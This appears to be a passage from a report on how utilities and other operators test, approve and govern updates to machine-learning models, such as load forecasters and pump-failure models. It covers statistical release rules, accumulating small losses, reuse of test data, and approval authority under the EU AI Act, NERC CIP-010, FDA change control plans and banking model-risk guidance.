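No rule was best in every case. With equal training data, neither version of the 32-record test was materially better on average than releasing every candidate. ADWIN at its default settings did materially worse on all three drifting datasets, largely because it rarely triggered retraining. The ranking of the rules also changed with the size of the candidates' training sets, so a ranking based on candidates trained on too little data may not hold for those trained on more.

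The 32-record test was more useful when candidates had too little data. On unchanged CICIDS2017 traffic, rejecting ties reduced the average loss from 1.70 points to 0.03. The load forecaster could face the same problem, because a candidate trained on the few weeks since the data centre opened has far less data than the model it would replace. Tests added little in other cases, but that result is an average over many updates, and a utility that releases a dozen models a year has good reason to test for the one bad candidate.

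### How small losses add up

Suppose the operator of the load forecaster approves a monthly update if its error is no more than 0.1 percentage points above that of the model in service. Each update might be slightly less accurate because it uses fewer inputs or costs less to run. If each one is 0.1 points worse than the last, ten updates raise the error from 2.0 to 3.0 percent, the level the operator considers harmful, even though every approval followed the rule. A drift alarm might also miss the increase if engineers reset its baseline at every release.

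Measurement error weakens the rule further. With 28 days of test data and the day-to-day variation assumed earlier, a candidate that is actually 0.2 points worse would pass the 0.1-point limit about one time in seven. The engineer would need about 96 days of test data to measure the difference to within 0.1 points, three times as long as the gap between updates.

Drug regulators call this problem "bio-creep". A trial may show that a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one, the next trial may compare another drug with the new one, and so on. Feng and colleagues simulated the same process for medical software that classifies patients as ill or healthy. Under their rule, an update was acceptable if it was better on either sensitivity (the share of ill patients detected) or specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared), and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other.

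In one simulation, each of the developer's proposals gained 1.25 points on one of the two measures and lost 2.5 on the other, and the measure that gained alternated. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then repeatedly declined and recovered. The table gives the specificity of the last approved model, averaged over 50 runs. Sensitivity was almost the same.

| Approval rule | Gradually declining proposals | Proposals that improve, then fluctuate |
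|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 0.787 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the last approved model | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the first model | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved model, and limit errors across tests | 0.781 | 0.799 |

When the proposed updates got worse, comparing each one with its immediate predecessor led to a loss of nearly 7 points. Using the first model as a fixed reference prevented most of that loss. But when the proposals improved at first, this rule later approved updates that were much worse than the model in service, because they were still better than the first model.

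The last rule in the table avoids both problems. A candidate must pass a test against every previously approved model, starting with the oldest, and testing stops at the first failure. The rule also sets the strictness of each test so that the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 consecutive periods is at most 0.2. For a load forecaster whose error fell from 2.0 to 1.8 percent, a fixed reference of 2.0 would allow the error to rise to 2.1 percent, while comparison with every approved model would allow it to rise only to 1.9 percent.

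Controlling errors in this way also delays good updates. In a simulation where every proposal improved both measures by 4 points, specificity over the whole period averaged 0.753 under this rule and 0.790 when every update was approved.

### When the reference becomes outdated

A fixed reference can be either an old model, scored on current data, or an old score. Both become outdated when conditions change. Suppose the operator keeps the January forecaster as its reference. After the data centre opens, that model's error is 3.0 percent, so a candidate with an error of 3.1 percent would pass. If the reference is instead January's score of 2.0 percent, the limit is 2.1 percent. But if the load has become harder for any model to predict, every candidate might exceed that limit, and the degraded model would stay in service.

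Comparing a candidate with every approved model doesn't solve this. When Feng and colleagues simulated models whose ranking kept changing, specificity averaged 0.687 under the error-controlled rule and 0.711 when the first model was kept. They recommend using such rules only if the ranking is fairly stable. They also suggest that routine updates could be approved automatically, with experts doing a full review every couple of years.

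The operator can reduce the problem by keeping test data from several periods. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) proposes measuring an updated medical model's "retention", meaning its performance on earlier datasets. Low retention is a concern if those datasets still represent some current patients. For the load forecaster, losing accuracy on last winter's freeze would matter because another freeze could come, but losing accuracy on ordinary days before the data centre opened would matter much less.

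A sensible policy for the load forecaster would limit the loss of accuracy from each update and also the total loss over a year, perhaps to 0.2 points. Engineers would score the candidate, the model in service and the best earlier models on the same recent days. Anyone who wanted to change the baseline for these comparisons would have to explain what had changed on the grid, so that a new baseline could not hide a year of small losses.

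### Using the same test data again

Test scores also become less reliable when engineers use the same test data to choose between many candidates. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an artificial example with 50 comparisons on one set of 200 cases. The winning candidate scored 92.0 percent on that set but 86.0 percent, about its true accuracy, on another 200 unused cases.

Chance alone can explain a gap of that size. If a model's true accuracy is 86 percent, its score on 200 random cases has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent scores from equally good models would average about 5.5 points (2.2 standard errors) above the true accuracy, so choosing the highest score mostly selects for luck. Real candidates resemble one another, which usually makes the overestimate smaller, but engineers can increase it by adjusting each new candidate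 to fix the last one's mistakes on the test.

There is evidence that reusing test data does less harm in practice. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites studies of the image dataset ImageNet and of competitions on the website Kaggle, in which models' rankings on reused data closely matched their rankings on new data. However, a ranking can hold even if every score is too high, and an approver may need to know whether the true error is below a limit. The
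 findings also may not apply to a water utility with only ten pump failures to test on, since ImageNet's test set has tens of thousands of images.

A test set can be reliably reused fewer times when each evaluation reports more detail. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), the number of test cases needed for reliable reuse grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions when a benchmark has only a few criteria, but with the square root when it has many. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 would therefore require about ten times as many cases with many criteria, compared with three times as many with a few. This is a worst-case result, but it applies to an operator who wants separate scores for every season and hour.

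One remedy is to tell the developers only whether a candidate passed. Even that gives them some information, because they will build a different model after a pass than after a failure. Over ten tests, they could submit any of 1,023 different models, depending on the earlier results. Dividing a 5 percent error allowance equally among these would leave about 1 in 20,000 for each test, a standard so strict that it would reject many good updates.

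*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) presents methods that waste less of the error allowance. When a candidate passes, its share becomes available for later tests. Some of the methods also account for the similarity between successive models. In the paper's experiments, the methods kept the rate of bad approvals under control and approved substantially more good updates than earlier approaches.

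The load forecaster is easier to test on new data because every month supplies new days, but its rare events are harder to replace. If engineers test every monthly candidate on the same freeze, they will have used it 12 times within a year. They should keep at least one such event sealed until the final test and report only whether the candidate passed. Nearly all of the pump model's data is also hard to replace.

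### What the test report should contain

An approver needs a report detailed enough to show any reason to refuse the model. If the report on a new load forecaster states only that the average error fell from 3.0 to 2.2 percent, the obvious decision is to approve it. The following hypothetical results make the decision harder.

| Condition | Days | In service | Candidate | Difference, with 95% interval |
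|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recent days | 28 | 3.0% | 2.2% | −0.8 (−1.0 to −0.6) |
| Mild days | 24 | 2.9% | 2.0% | −0.9 (−1.1 to −0.7) |
| Hot days | 4 | 3.6% | 3.4% | −0.2 (−1.0 to +0.6) |
| Stored freeze | 3 | 3.4% | 5.1% | +1.7 (+0.5 to +2.9) |

The candidate is clearly better on mild days, may be better or worse on hot ones, and is worse in a freeze. The approver could release it in May on condition that engineers retrain it with more winter data before December. An approver who saw only the overall average would have no reason to consider that option. Without the intervals, the small gain on hot days would look like an established fact.

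The report should describe known failures in terms that control-room operators can use, such as "forecasts are too low below minus 10 degrees". For models that raise warnings, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend comparing false positives with the rate of real events. When real events are rare, even a false-positive rate that sounds low can make most warnings wrong. If 10 out of 200 pumps are about to fail, a model that catches eight of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the healthy ones will produce 27 warnings, only eight of them correct.

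The approver also needs to know which data the engineers used for training, how many candidates they tried, and how often they had used the test set before. The report should show how the candidate compares with earlier approved models, so that the approver can see a series of small losses in performance.

The report should also estimate the effect of keeping the old model. If each percentage point of error costs $5,000 a day, as assumed earlier, keeping the old load forecaster would cost about $4,000 a day. Delaying release by a month for further tests would cost about $120,000, which the approver can weigh against what the tests might reveal.

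Fernández-Barrios and colleagues show that cautious release rules can forgo large gains in accuracy. They replayed real network traffic in time order 13 times, and releasing every candidate always did at least as well overall as never updating. In one replay, a detector trained on Wednesday's traffic had a balanced accuracy of 51.8 percent on Friday's, barely better than guessing. Releasing every retrained detector added 35.3 points, the 32-record test that rejected ties added 28.8, and a rule that required much stronger statistical evidence added 0.9. Tests did better when the old detector was still working. In a replay where it scored 82.9 percent, rejecting ties added 11.1 points and releasing everything added 8.4.

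Testers may have to report that nobody knows which version of the pump model is better. The approver could then decide to keep both models and have the utility inspect every pump that either one flags. That would cost more than following one model, but each inspection would add evidence for the next decision.

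## Which model changes need fresh approval

The third premise in the case for human approval is that every material change to the model reaches a person who can refuse it. Whether this is true depends on which changes count as material. Approvers spend their time on updates that change almost nothing if the definition is too broad, and harmful changes can go live without review if it is too narrow.

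### When a changed model counts as a new one

An operator could require fresh approval whenever a model has new parameters, behaves differently, serves a new purpose or creates a new risk. A change often meets some of these tests but not others.

New parameters are the easiest change to detect, because software can compare the model file with the approved copy. But the load forecaster gets new parameters every time engineers retrain it, even if they keep the same inputs, settings and type of model and the forecasts barely change. ERCOT retrains some of its models from scratch every day. If each new set of parameters needed approval, an operator with 40 such models would need 14,600 approvals a year. At ten minutes each, these would take more than 2,400 hours, more than a full-time job. Under continuous learning, the parameters would change again before anyone could finish reviewing the last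 change.

A check on parameters also misses important changes. Suppose the water utility overhauls every pump with an estimated failure risk above 25 percent, and a manager lowers this threshold to 15 percent. The model file stays the same, but crews will overhaul more pumps. If the manager instead raises the threshold of the drift alarm, the model file and the list of flagged pumps both stay the same, but the utility will take longer to notice when the model degrades.

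A test of the model's behaviour would catch the new warning threshold, but it can miss a recalibrated sensor. After a technician corrects the flow meter from the earlier example, the pump model still gives the same output for the same readings, so a test on stored readings would find no change. But the meter now gives different readings for a worn pump, and the model rates that pump as healthier than before. To detect this change, the utility has to compare the model's outputs for the same pumps before and after the correction.

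A model's behaviour can also change a lot while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose 10 pumps are about to fail, and two versions of the model each flag 12 pumps, eight of them correctly. The two lists must share at least six failing pumps, but the other six pumps on each list could all be different. Half of the new version's warnings could then be for pumps that the old version did not flag.

A new purpose justifies fresh approval even if nothing else has changed. If a grid operator starts using the load forecast to decide when to disconnect customers, an error that once wasted fuel could black out a neighbourhood. But purpose can't be the only test, because none of the changes described above would alter it.

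Approval exists to control risk, but nobody can tell whether an update adds risk just by inspecting its file. Estimating the risk requires the same evidence that the approver would review, so an engineer who decides that an update adds no risk, and so needs no fresh approval, has in effect approved it.

Vendor changes are the hardest to classify. Suppose the water utility uses a hosted language model to read technicians' notes and record whether each overhaul found a cracked bearing, and the vendor replaces the model without telling anyone. The utility has no model file to compare, so it can only test behaviour, for example on 200 stored notes with known answers. If the old version got 90 percent right, this test would reliably detect a fall to 75 percent, but a fall to 87 percent could be chance. If the new version records ordinary wear as a crack, the pump model will learn from those wrong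 records the next time engineers retrain it.

| Change | New parameters | New behaviour | New purpose | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower warning threshold | No | Yes | No | Probably |
| Retraining by the same recipe | Yes | Usually slight | No | Usually slight |
| Continuous learning | Yes, constantly | Slight each time, but can add up | No | Slight each time, but can add up |
| Recalibrated flow meter | No | Yes, for the same pump | No | Yes |
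| Vendor replaces hosted model | Yes, but hidden from the utility | Unknown until tested | No | Unknown until tested |

The tests work better in combination. Any new parameters, settings, sensor corrections or vendor versions should prompt a log entry and automatic tests. A person should have to approve the change if the results fall outside agreed limits or the purpose is new. Someone still has to choose the limits and know which sensors and vendors the model depends on.

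Even a full test of an updated model may miss harm to other systems that use its output. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper in a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, gives a hypothetical example from a hospital. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set its threshold for raising an alarm afterwards. The vendor of the first system retrains it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate. The alarm system may then perform worse, even though it hasn't changed, because the same risk score now describes a different group of patients. Software that sets a grid's reserves according to the load forecaster's usual errors could have the same problem after the forecaster is retrained.

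### What users cannot know about an update

People who use a model every day learn to correct for its errors. Suppose the load forecaster is usually 200 megawatts too low on humid evenings, so control-room operators add 200 megawatts. If engineers then release a version without this fault, operators who don't know about the change will keep adding 200 megawatts, and the figure they act on will usually be 200 megawatts too high.

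*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses update opacity, which occurs when expert users can't tell why a model's current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. The information they need may not exist because nobody logged the change. It may be out of reach, for example in a technical file that a doctor has no time to open during an emergency. Or users may read it and still not understand what it means for their decision.

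Telling users about every update would overload them, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold for disclosure. The provider lists the qualities that matter for the system, such as accuracy, robustness and security, and chooses a way to measure each. It then divides the possible results into levels. In a simple example with one measure, the boundaries between three levels are accuracies of 0.68 and 0.9. A change of level can lead to rollback or a new assessment. Within a level, the provider must disclose an update if

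Δ(m₀, mₜ) > ε

where m₀ is the set of measurements when the system entered service, mₜ is the set after the update, Δ is a measure of the distance between them, and ε is the threshold. One simple choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute differences.

Suppose the load forecaster's average error falls from 2.0 to 1.9 percent, and its bias on humid evenings goes from 2.0 percent too low to zero. The distance is 0.1 + 2.0 = 2.1, so with a threshold of 1.0 the operator would have to disclose the update. If the list had included only the average error, the distance would have been 0.1 and the operator would not have had to tell the control room. The rule therefore works only if the list includes a measure of the behavior that changes.

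Comparing every update only with the original model also creates problems. One update might raise evening forecasts to 0.9 percent above the original model's, and the next might lower them to 0.9 percent below. Neither would cross the 1.0 percent threshold, but on a 10,000-megawatt grid the second update would shift the forecasts by 180 megawatts. Comparing each update with the previous version as well would catch this sudden shift. Another problem is that once a model has crossed the threshold, every later update requires a notice until the model's measurements return close to the original ones, even if nothing has changed since the last notice.

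Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate their proposal with a hypothetical system that helps doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. New firmware on the hospitals' scanners changes the images, so the vendor retrains the model. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the system now recommends transferring some elderly patients more often. The paper proposes a short notice on the doctor's screen that names the affected group and links to a summary. Managers would get a fuller account, auditors would get the complete record, and the hospital would confirm that it had received the notice.

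The proposal is conceptual, and the paper doesn't test whether such notices change what doctors do. Disclosure also differs from approval, since a notice that arrives with the update tells users about the change but gives nobody a chance to refuse it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, these include AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The definition adopted in 2024 says a safety component is one that performs a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails. A forecaster that only guides fuel purchases is probably not a safety component, but it might be if it decided when to disconnect customers. The pump model may or may not be one, depending on what happens when a pump breaks down.

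The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must complete a conformity assessment before release, which checks the system against requirements such as those on data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in service, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

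Monthly retraining by a fixed recipe would therefore probably not need a new assessment if the provider had planned for it. The Act doesn't settle whether a model that stays frozen between monthly releases "continues to learn", although Ferrario and Hatherley apply the exemption to periodic retraining. The answer may not matter much, because a planned change generally falls outside the definition of a substantial modification.

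Other cases are less clear. In one of CERRE's examples, an employer uses the vendor's settings menu to lower the score that job applicants need to be shortlisted. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. In another, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model underneath the hiring system. Whether the replacement counts as substantial depends partly on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. Providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to describe future changes, since a broad description could spare them later assessments.

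Under Article 43(2), the provider of an infrastructure system listed in Annex III carries out any new assessment itself, without an independent body. A utility that substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought becomes the provider under the Act and must do the assessment itself.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept automated output without checking it enough), and override or stop the system. But Article 14 does not require these people to approve updates to the system.

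Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. This last duty is relevant to the recalibrated flow meter, even though the recalibration may not count as a change to the AI system.

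These duties do not apply yet. For Annex III systems, including those in critical infrastructure, they start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The amendment that postponed the start date entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The Act's 2024 text exempts most high-risk systems already in service on the start date unless their design later changes significantly, so an update could bring an old model under the Act for the first time.

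### Configuration control on the North American grid

CIP-010 is a mandatory security standard for computer systems important to North America's high-voltage grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes it, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it for the United States. The current version, CIP-010-4, requires grid companies to record each covered system's operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches as a baseline. They must authorise and document any change that departs from this baseline.

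The baseline doesn't have to record a model's parameters, training data or accuracy, so whether a vendor's model change alters it depends on how the change is delivered. A new version of commercial software changes the recorded version number, and the company has to authorise the change. A new parameter file that the existing software loads as data may leave every item in the baseline the same. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, nothing changes on the company's own system.

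The next version moves away from the baseline. FERC approved it in March 2026, partly because virtual machines don't stay on fixed servers (*Virtualization Reliability Standards*, 2026). It takes effect in 2028, on 1 April according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), although FERC's formula appears to give 1 July. Companies can adopt it early, but not before late November 2026.

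NERC's *CIP-010-5* requires a company to authorise changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls", such as network access, malware protection, logging or passwords. It gives software updates as an example of changes that may do so, but the company defines which changes qualify. For the most critical systems, the company must also test these changes before they go live to ensure that they don't weaken the required security controls.

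Suppose a vendor updates a load forecaster on one of these systems, and its error rises from 2.0 to 5.0 percent. If the security controls still work, the company could comply with every part of CIP-010-5 without ever examining the forecasts. This is reasonable for a security standard, but complying with CIP-010-5 is therefore no evidence that anyone approved the model's performance. Mondaq's overview warned that change-management rules may be hard to satisfy, but the greater danger under CIP-010-5 may be that the rules don't cover the change at all.

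*AI Change Management for Utilities*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, suggests that other changes might never enter a utility's approval process. A vendor could switch on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier, or an employee could connect an approved tool to a new data source.

Parts of the standard would still be useful for models. Before installing software, companies must verify its source and check that nobody has altered it, where the supplier makes this possible. They must also check the most critical systems for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. A utility could choose to apply these checks to model files and add an accuracy test.

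NERC also accepts records that authorise a system to make changes automatically. The company then approves the process once, not each change it produces.

### The FDA's change control plans

Advance approval means approving a specified range of future changes, with the tests each must pass, before anyone makes them. Its most developed form comes from medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan together with a device, and reviews the two together. Under the agency's 2024 guidance, a plan has three parts:

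- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, and sets the results that a change must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

Ferrario and Hatherley describe an earlier version with two parts, which correspond roughly to the description and the protocol, plus monitoring of performance in real use.

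A manufacturer can release a change without a new submission if the change follows an authorised plan. A significant change usually needs a new submission if the plan doesn't describe it, if it fails the plan's tests, or if it alters the device's intended use. For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain a lung cancer detection model to work with another brand of scanner, but not to detect heart disease as well.

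There is little evidence on how well these plans work. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of past and current FDA submissions that found persistent gaps in the technical details needed to evaluate a model's reliability and changes. If a plan has similar gaps, a reviewer can't tell what it permits. But the audits concern documentation, so they don't show whether updates made under a plan are safer than updates approved one at a time.

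A grid operator could write such a plan for its load forecaster. The figures here are hypothetical.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Monthly retraining with the same inputs and type of model |
| Test on recent data | Error over the last 28 days no higher than that of the model in service |
| Test on rare events | Error of no more than 4.0 percent on a stored freeze |
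| Changes that need separate approval | New inputs, new purpose, new vendor software, or any failed test |
| Expiry | After 12 months |

The candidate in the earlier test report would pass the recent-data test but fail the rare-events test, because its error on the stored freeze data was 5.1 percent. The software would therefore not release it, and a person would decide whether to use it until winter.

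### The case for advance approval

The argument that a plan can replace separate approval of each update has four premises.

1. Waiting for a person to approve every update does more harm than the review prevents.
2. The operator can describe the permitted changes in advance.
3. Tests chosen in advance can tell a good update from a bad one.
4. Any change that falls outside the plan or fails a test reaches a person before release.

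The first premise is plausible for models that need frequent updates. In the earlier cost example, a three-week wait for approval added $1,050 a day in forecast errors. A person reviewing dozens of retrained models a day would also have little time for each. The premise is weak for the pump model, which the utility might retrain once a year. A few weeks' delay would rarely matter, and a person could easily review each update.

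The permitted changes are easy to describe when engineers retrain a model by a fixed procedure. This is much harder when a vendor controls the change, because the utility can't describe a language model that the vendor hasn't built yet. The utility could leave such replacements out of the plan, but the vendor would then need to announce them and keep the old version available during testing. A plan can also be too vague to exclude anything. For example, "retraining to maintain performance" could cover new inputs, less training data or a different type of model.

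The third premise depends on the quality of the tests. The load forecaster produces enough new results each month to confirm a large improvement, and the plan can also cap the total loss of accuracy over a year so that small losses don't accumulate. For the pump model, a test written in advance would rely on the same handful of recorded failures as any other test. As CERRE's hospital example illustrates, an update can pass every test of its own accuracy and still disrupt a system that uses its output, so the plan should also include a test of downstream systems.

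The fourth premise fails if nobody notices a change. If a technician recalibrates a flow meter without telling the engineers, or a vendor silently replaces a hosted model, there is no candidate model to test and the plan never takes effect.

The most serious objection concerns unforeseen drift. An operator most needs to retrain a model when the world has changed in a way the model wasn't built for, and a plan is least likely to mention those changes. A French load-forecasting plan written in 2019 would not have included a national lockdown.

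One reply is that a plan can limit how engineers change the model and test the result, even if it doesn't name the cause of the drift. In the first month of the French lockdown, the version of EDF's model that adapted quickly had an error of 2.73 percent, well below the original's. A plan that required the new version to be at least as accurate as the old one would have allowed the switch, but a plan with a fixed error limit of 2.5 percent would have blocked it and left the worse model in service unless a person stepped in.

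This reply is limited because a model can pass the test and still cause trouble later. For example, lockdown data made some year-ahead forecasts too low, and a test on the most recent weeks could not have revealed this. The plan could instead be suspended whenever the error jumps well beyond its normal range, so that a person reviews the next update. That would work for the load forecaster but not for the pump model, whose errors take months to appear.

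Defenders of advance approval can also point out that a person who reviews each update can't foresee the future either, and relies on much the same test results as the software does. But a person may know things that aren't in the data. In March 2020, any approver in France would have known about the lockdown and could have asked how its end would affect the model.

Approving an update plan in advance makes most sense for routine updates to a load forecaster while its errors are normal. After an unexplained jump in error, a person should approve the next update, even if it passes every test in the plan.

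## Who has authority to approve an update

Limits and update plans protect the public only if a specific person can refuse changes that fall outside them. A vendor, several engineers and control room staff all handle a new load forecaster, and each could reasonably assume that someone else has the authority to refuse it.

### Five jobs

An update involves five jobs. One person recommends the new model, another tests it, and a third approves it. Someone then releases it by copying the right file to the live system and confirming that it runs. Someone is also accountable for the update, and must explain the decision and pay for the repair if the forecasts go wrong.

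Testing an update is different from approving it, though a good test report can make approval seem settled. The candidate in the earlier report was 0.8 points better on recent days and 1.7 points worse in a freeze. Deciding whether to accept that trade-off in May requires knowledge of how to run a grid, which skill in statistics doesn't provide. Approval is also different from release, since a technician could still install last month's file after a sound approval.

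Suppose one engineer, acting honestly, does all five jobs. She builds several candidates, picks the one with the best score, and tests it on the conditions she had in mind when she built it. If she never thought about freezes, neither the model nor the test covers them. She then approves her own report, and if the forecasts fail in January, she also writes the account of what happened.

The opposite fault is to leave a task assigned to nobody. For example, a vendor might test a new version on other utilities' data and expect each customer to test it locally. The customer's engineers see "tested" in the release notes and install it. Both sides think they have done their share, but nobody has tested the model on the customer's grid. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that operators define the roles of data owners, model developers and end users, partly to avoid confusion about responsibility after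 an incident.

The party that releases an update may also not be the one that has to handle its effects. When a provider's faulty update set Australian wind and solar forecasts to zero in 2025, the market operator had to deal with the surplus power.

Approving an update does not settle who is liable if it fails. According to Mondaq's overview, if AI contributes to a failure at a power plant, injured parties might sue the vendor for a defective algorithm or the plant's owner for inadequate oversight, testing or validation. If the AI controls safety-critical systems, a court might hold the owner liable even without negligence. The plant's insurance may exclude losses related to AI. The three liability theories are possibilities, not decided cases, but two of them would make the owner liable. An operator that lets its vendor approve updates may therefore still bear much of the liability.

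### Four places to put the decision

**The vendor decides.** The vendor knows what it changed and sees how the new version performs for many customers, so it may find a fault before any one customer could. This arrangement works best for urgent repairs to defects that affect everyone. Its weakness is that the vendor judges an update by its effect on customers as a whole. Suppose an update lowers the error by 0.4 points at 17 utilities and raises it by 1.0 point at three. The average error falls by almost 0.2 points, so the vendor has good reason to release an update that the three utilities have good reason to refuse.

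**The operator's engineers decide.** They know the plant, the meters and the history of odd readings, and they can act the same day. This may be enough for a load forecaster they retrain every month and can score every morning, because a mistaken approval soon shows up in the forecast errors. It is much less safe for the pump model, where they could be wrong for a year without finding out. They may also find it hard to say no to a manager who has promised the new model to the board.

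**An independent reviewer or committee decides.** People who didn't build the model are more likely to ask about the freeze. A committee can also weigh questions that testing can't settle, such as whether to pay for extra pump inspections while nobody knows which version is better. But if a committee meets monthly, a candidate waits about 15 days on average, which costs $60,000 at the $4,000 a day in the earlier example. Members may also check less carefully because they rely on one another. Three reviewers who each catch 40 percent of bad models together catch about 78 percent even if their mistakes are independent, slightly fewer than one careful reviewer who catches 80 percent.

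**A regulator decides.** This makes most sense when an error would mainly hurt people who have no say in the operator's choices. A regulator could also look for harm that one operator's model does to its neighbours, as in RAND's grid simulations. If 50 utilities each retrained 40 models a month, and each review took two hours, the regulator would need only about 27 full-time reviewers. The greater difficulty is that those reviewers would have to understand 50 different networks. The operator might also come to rely on the regulator's approval instead of its own judgement.

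The best choice therefore depends on how quickly mistakes show up and whom they harm, and none of the four is best for every model a single utility runs.

### Independent challenge in banking

Banks have longer experience than most with the question of who should check a model. American regulators issued guidance on it in 2011 and replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The OCC announced the change to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

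Its central idea is "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective experts who can bring about changes to a model. They need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get changes made. A utility could apply the same three conditions to whoever approves its model updates. An outside professor may have expertise and independence but no power to stop a release. A plant manager has that power but may not understand the test report. The engineer who built the model usually has only the expertise.

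The guidance doesn't require a separate validation department. The Federal Reserve and its partners write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on organisational structure, though they warn that the people who develop models and those who validate them may have conflicting incentives. That flexibility would help a small water utility with two data engineers, where each could test the other's models and the head of operations could approve them.

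Banks, like utilities, may buy a model whose vendor doesn't reveal the code, data or method. The regulators still expect a bank to validate the model, using its own staff or outsiders, and to keep comparing the model's output with real outcomes. Internal audit checks whether the bank's whole system of model controls works, and generally doesn't repeat the validation.

The guidance places validation before a model's "first use" and lets the timing of later validation vary with the frequency and scope of changes, so it sets no rule for a model that a bank retrains every month. It mentions monitoring before and after a model is "approved for use" but leaves each bank to decide who approves it.

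The guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. According to the consultancy KPMG, the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including those two kinds. For now, the guidance would cover a bank's counterpart to the load forecaster but not its counterpart to the language model that reads technicians' notes.

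Approval authority differs in other sectors. The FDA authorises a device maker's plan for changes, while CIP-010 leaves authorisation to the grid company and covers only computer security. A bank, a device maker and a grid company could therefore retrain similar models by the same method and face quite different approval requirements.

### What the security agencies ask of operators

The December 2025 guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners is the closest thing to common advice for operators of critical infrastructure. It states that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of the plant and the people around it, but doesn't specify which humans are responsible.

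The agencies do recommend using an existing change management process to handle a passive AI system's advice. If the pump model's output calls for an overhaul, the utility should treat that like any other proposed change to the plant, so that a person reviews it before the work goes ahead. As recommended, the process doesn't cover putting a retrained model into live use, although an operator could easily extend it to require human review there too.

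The agencies warn that when software acts on equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They recommend limiting such control unless a person is in the loop. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to determine when a person should step in. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

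Their advice on vendors is more concrete. Operators should negotiate contracts that give them explicit details of AI features, and ask where the vendor hosts its models. The vendor should report any sign that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The contract should also state when certain AI features can be switched on or off, and leave that control with the operator.

These terms would only partly help with an unannounced update. A vendor that has found no fault in its new version has nothing to report under the disclosure term, even if the version would perform badly on one customer's grid. A switch that turns the forecaster off doesn't help an operator who wants to keep last week's version running. The agencies' list of contract terms doesn't include advance notice of a new model version or the right to postpone it, so an operator would have to add both.

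The agencies want senior leaders, technical experts and cybersecurity teams involved in governance, along with vendors where necessary. But they don't say who should approve a retrained model, and the document is voluntary. An operator could follow all of it and still have nobody with clear authority to refuse an update.

NIST may eventually fill some of this gap. In April 2026, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out a plan to adapt NIST's general AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. The profile would help operators choose ways to manage risk and turn their requirements into terms that developers and suppliers can act on. One example is a plant-monitoring system that watches for conditions outside the range in which engineers have verified it. Detecting such conditions would be a natural trigger for fresh approval, but the two-page note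 does not assign approval roles.

NIST's *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* was at an early stage on 7 April, when NIST last updated the project's web page. The page offered the concept note and invited people to join a "community of interest" that would comment on the work. Sheh and Stanley ask members to describe, among other things, governance problems peculiar to critical infrastructure. The lack of a named approver would be a good example to submit.

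### State regulators are still counting the models

As of August 2026, no US state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq. Arizona's commission had asked electric, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October.

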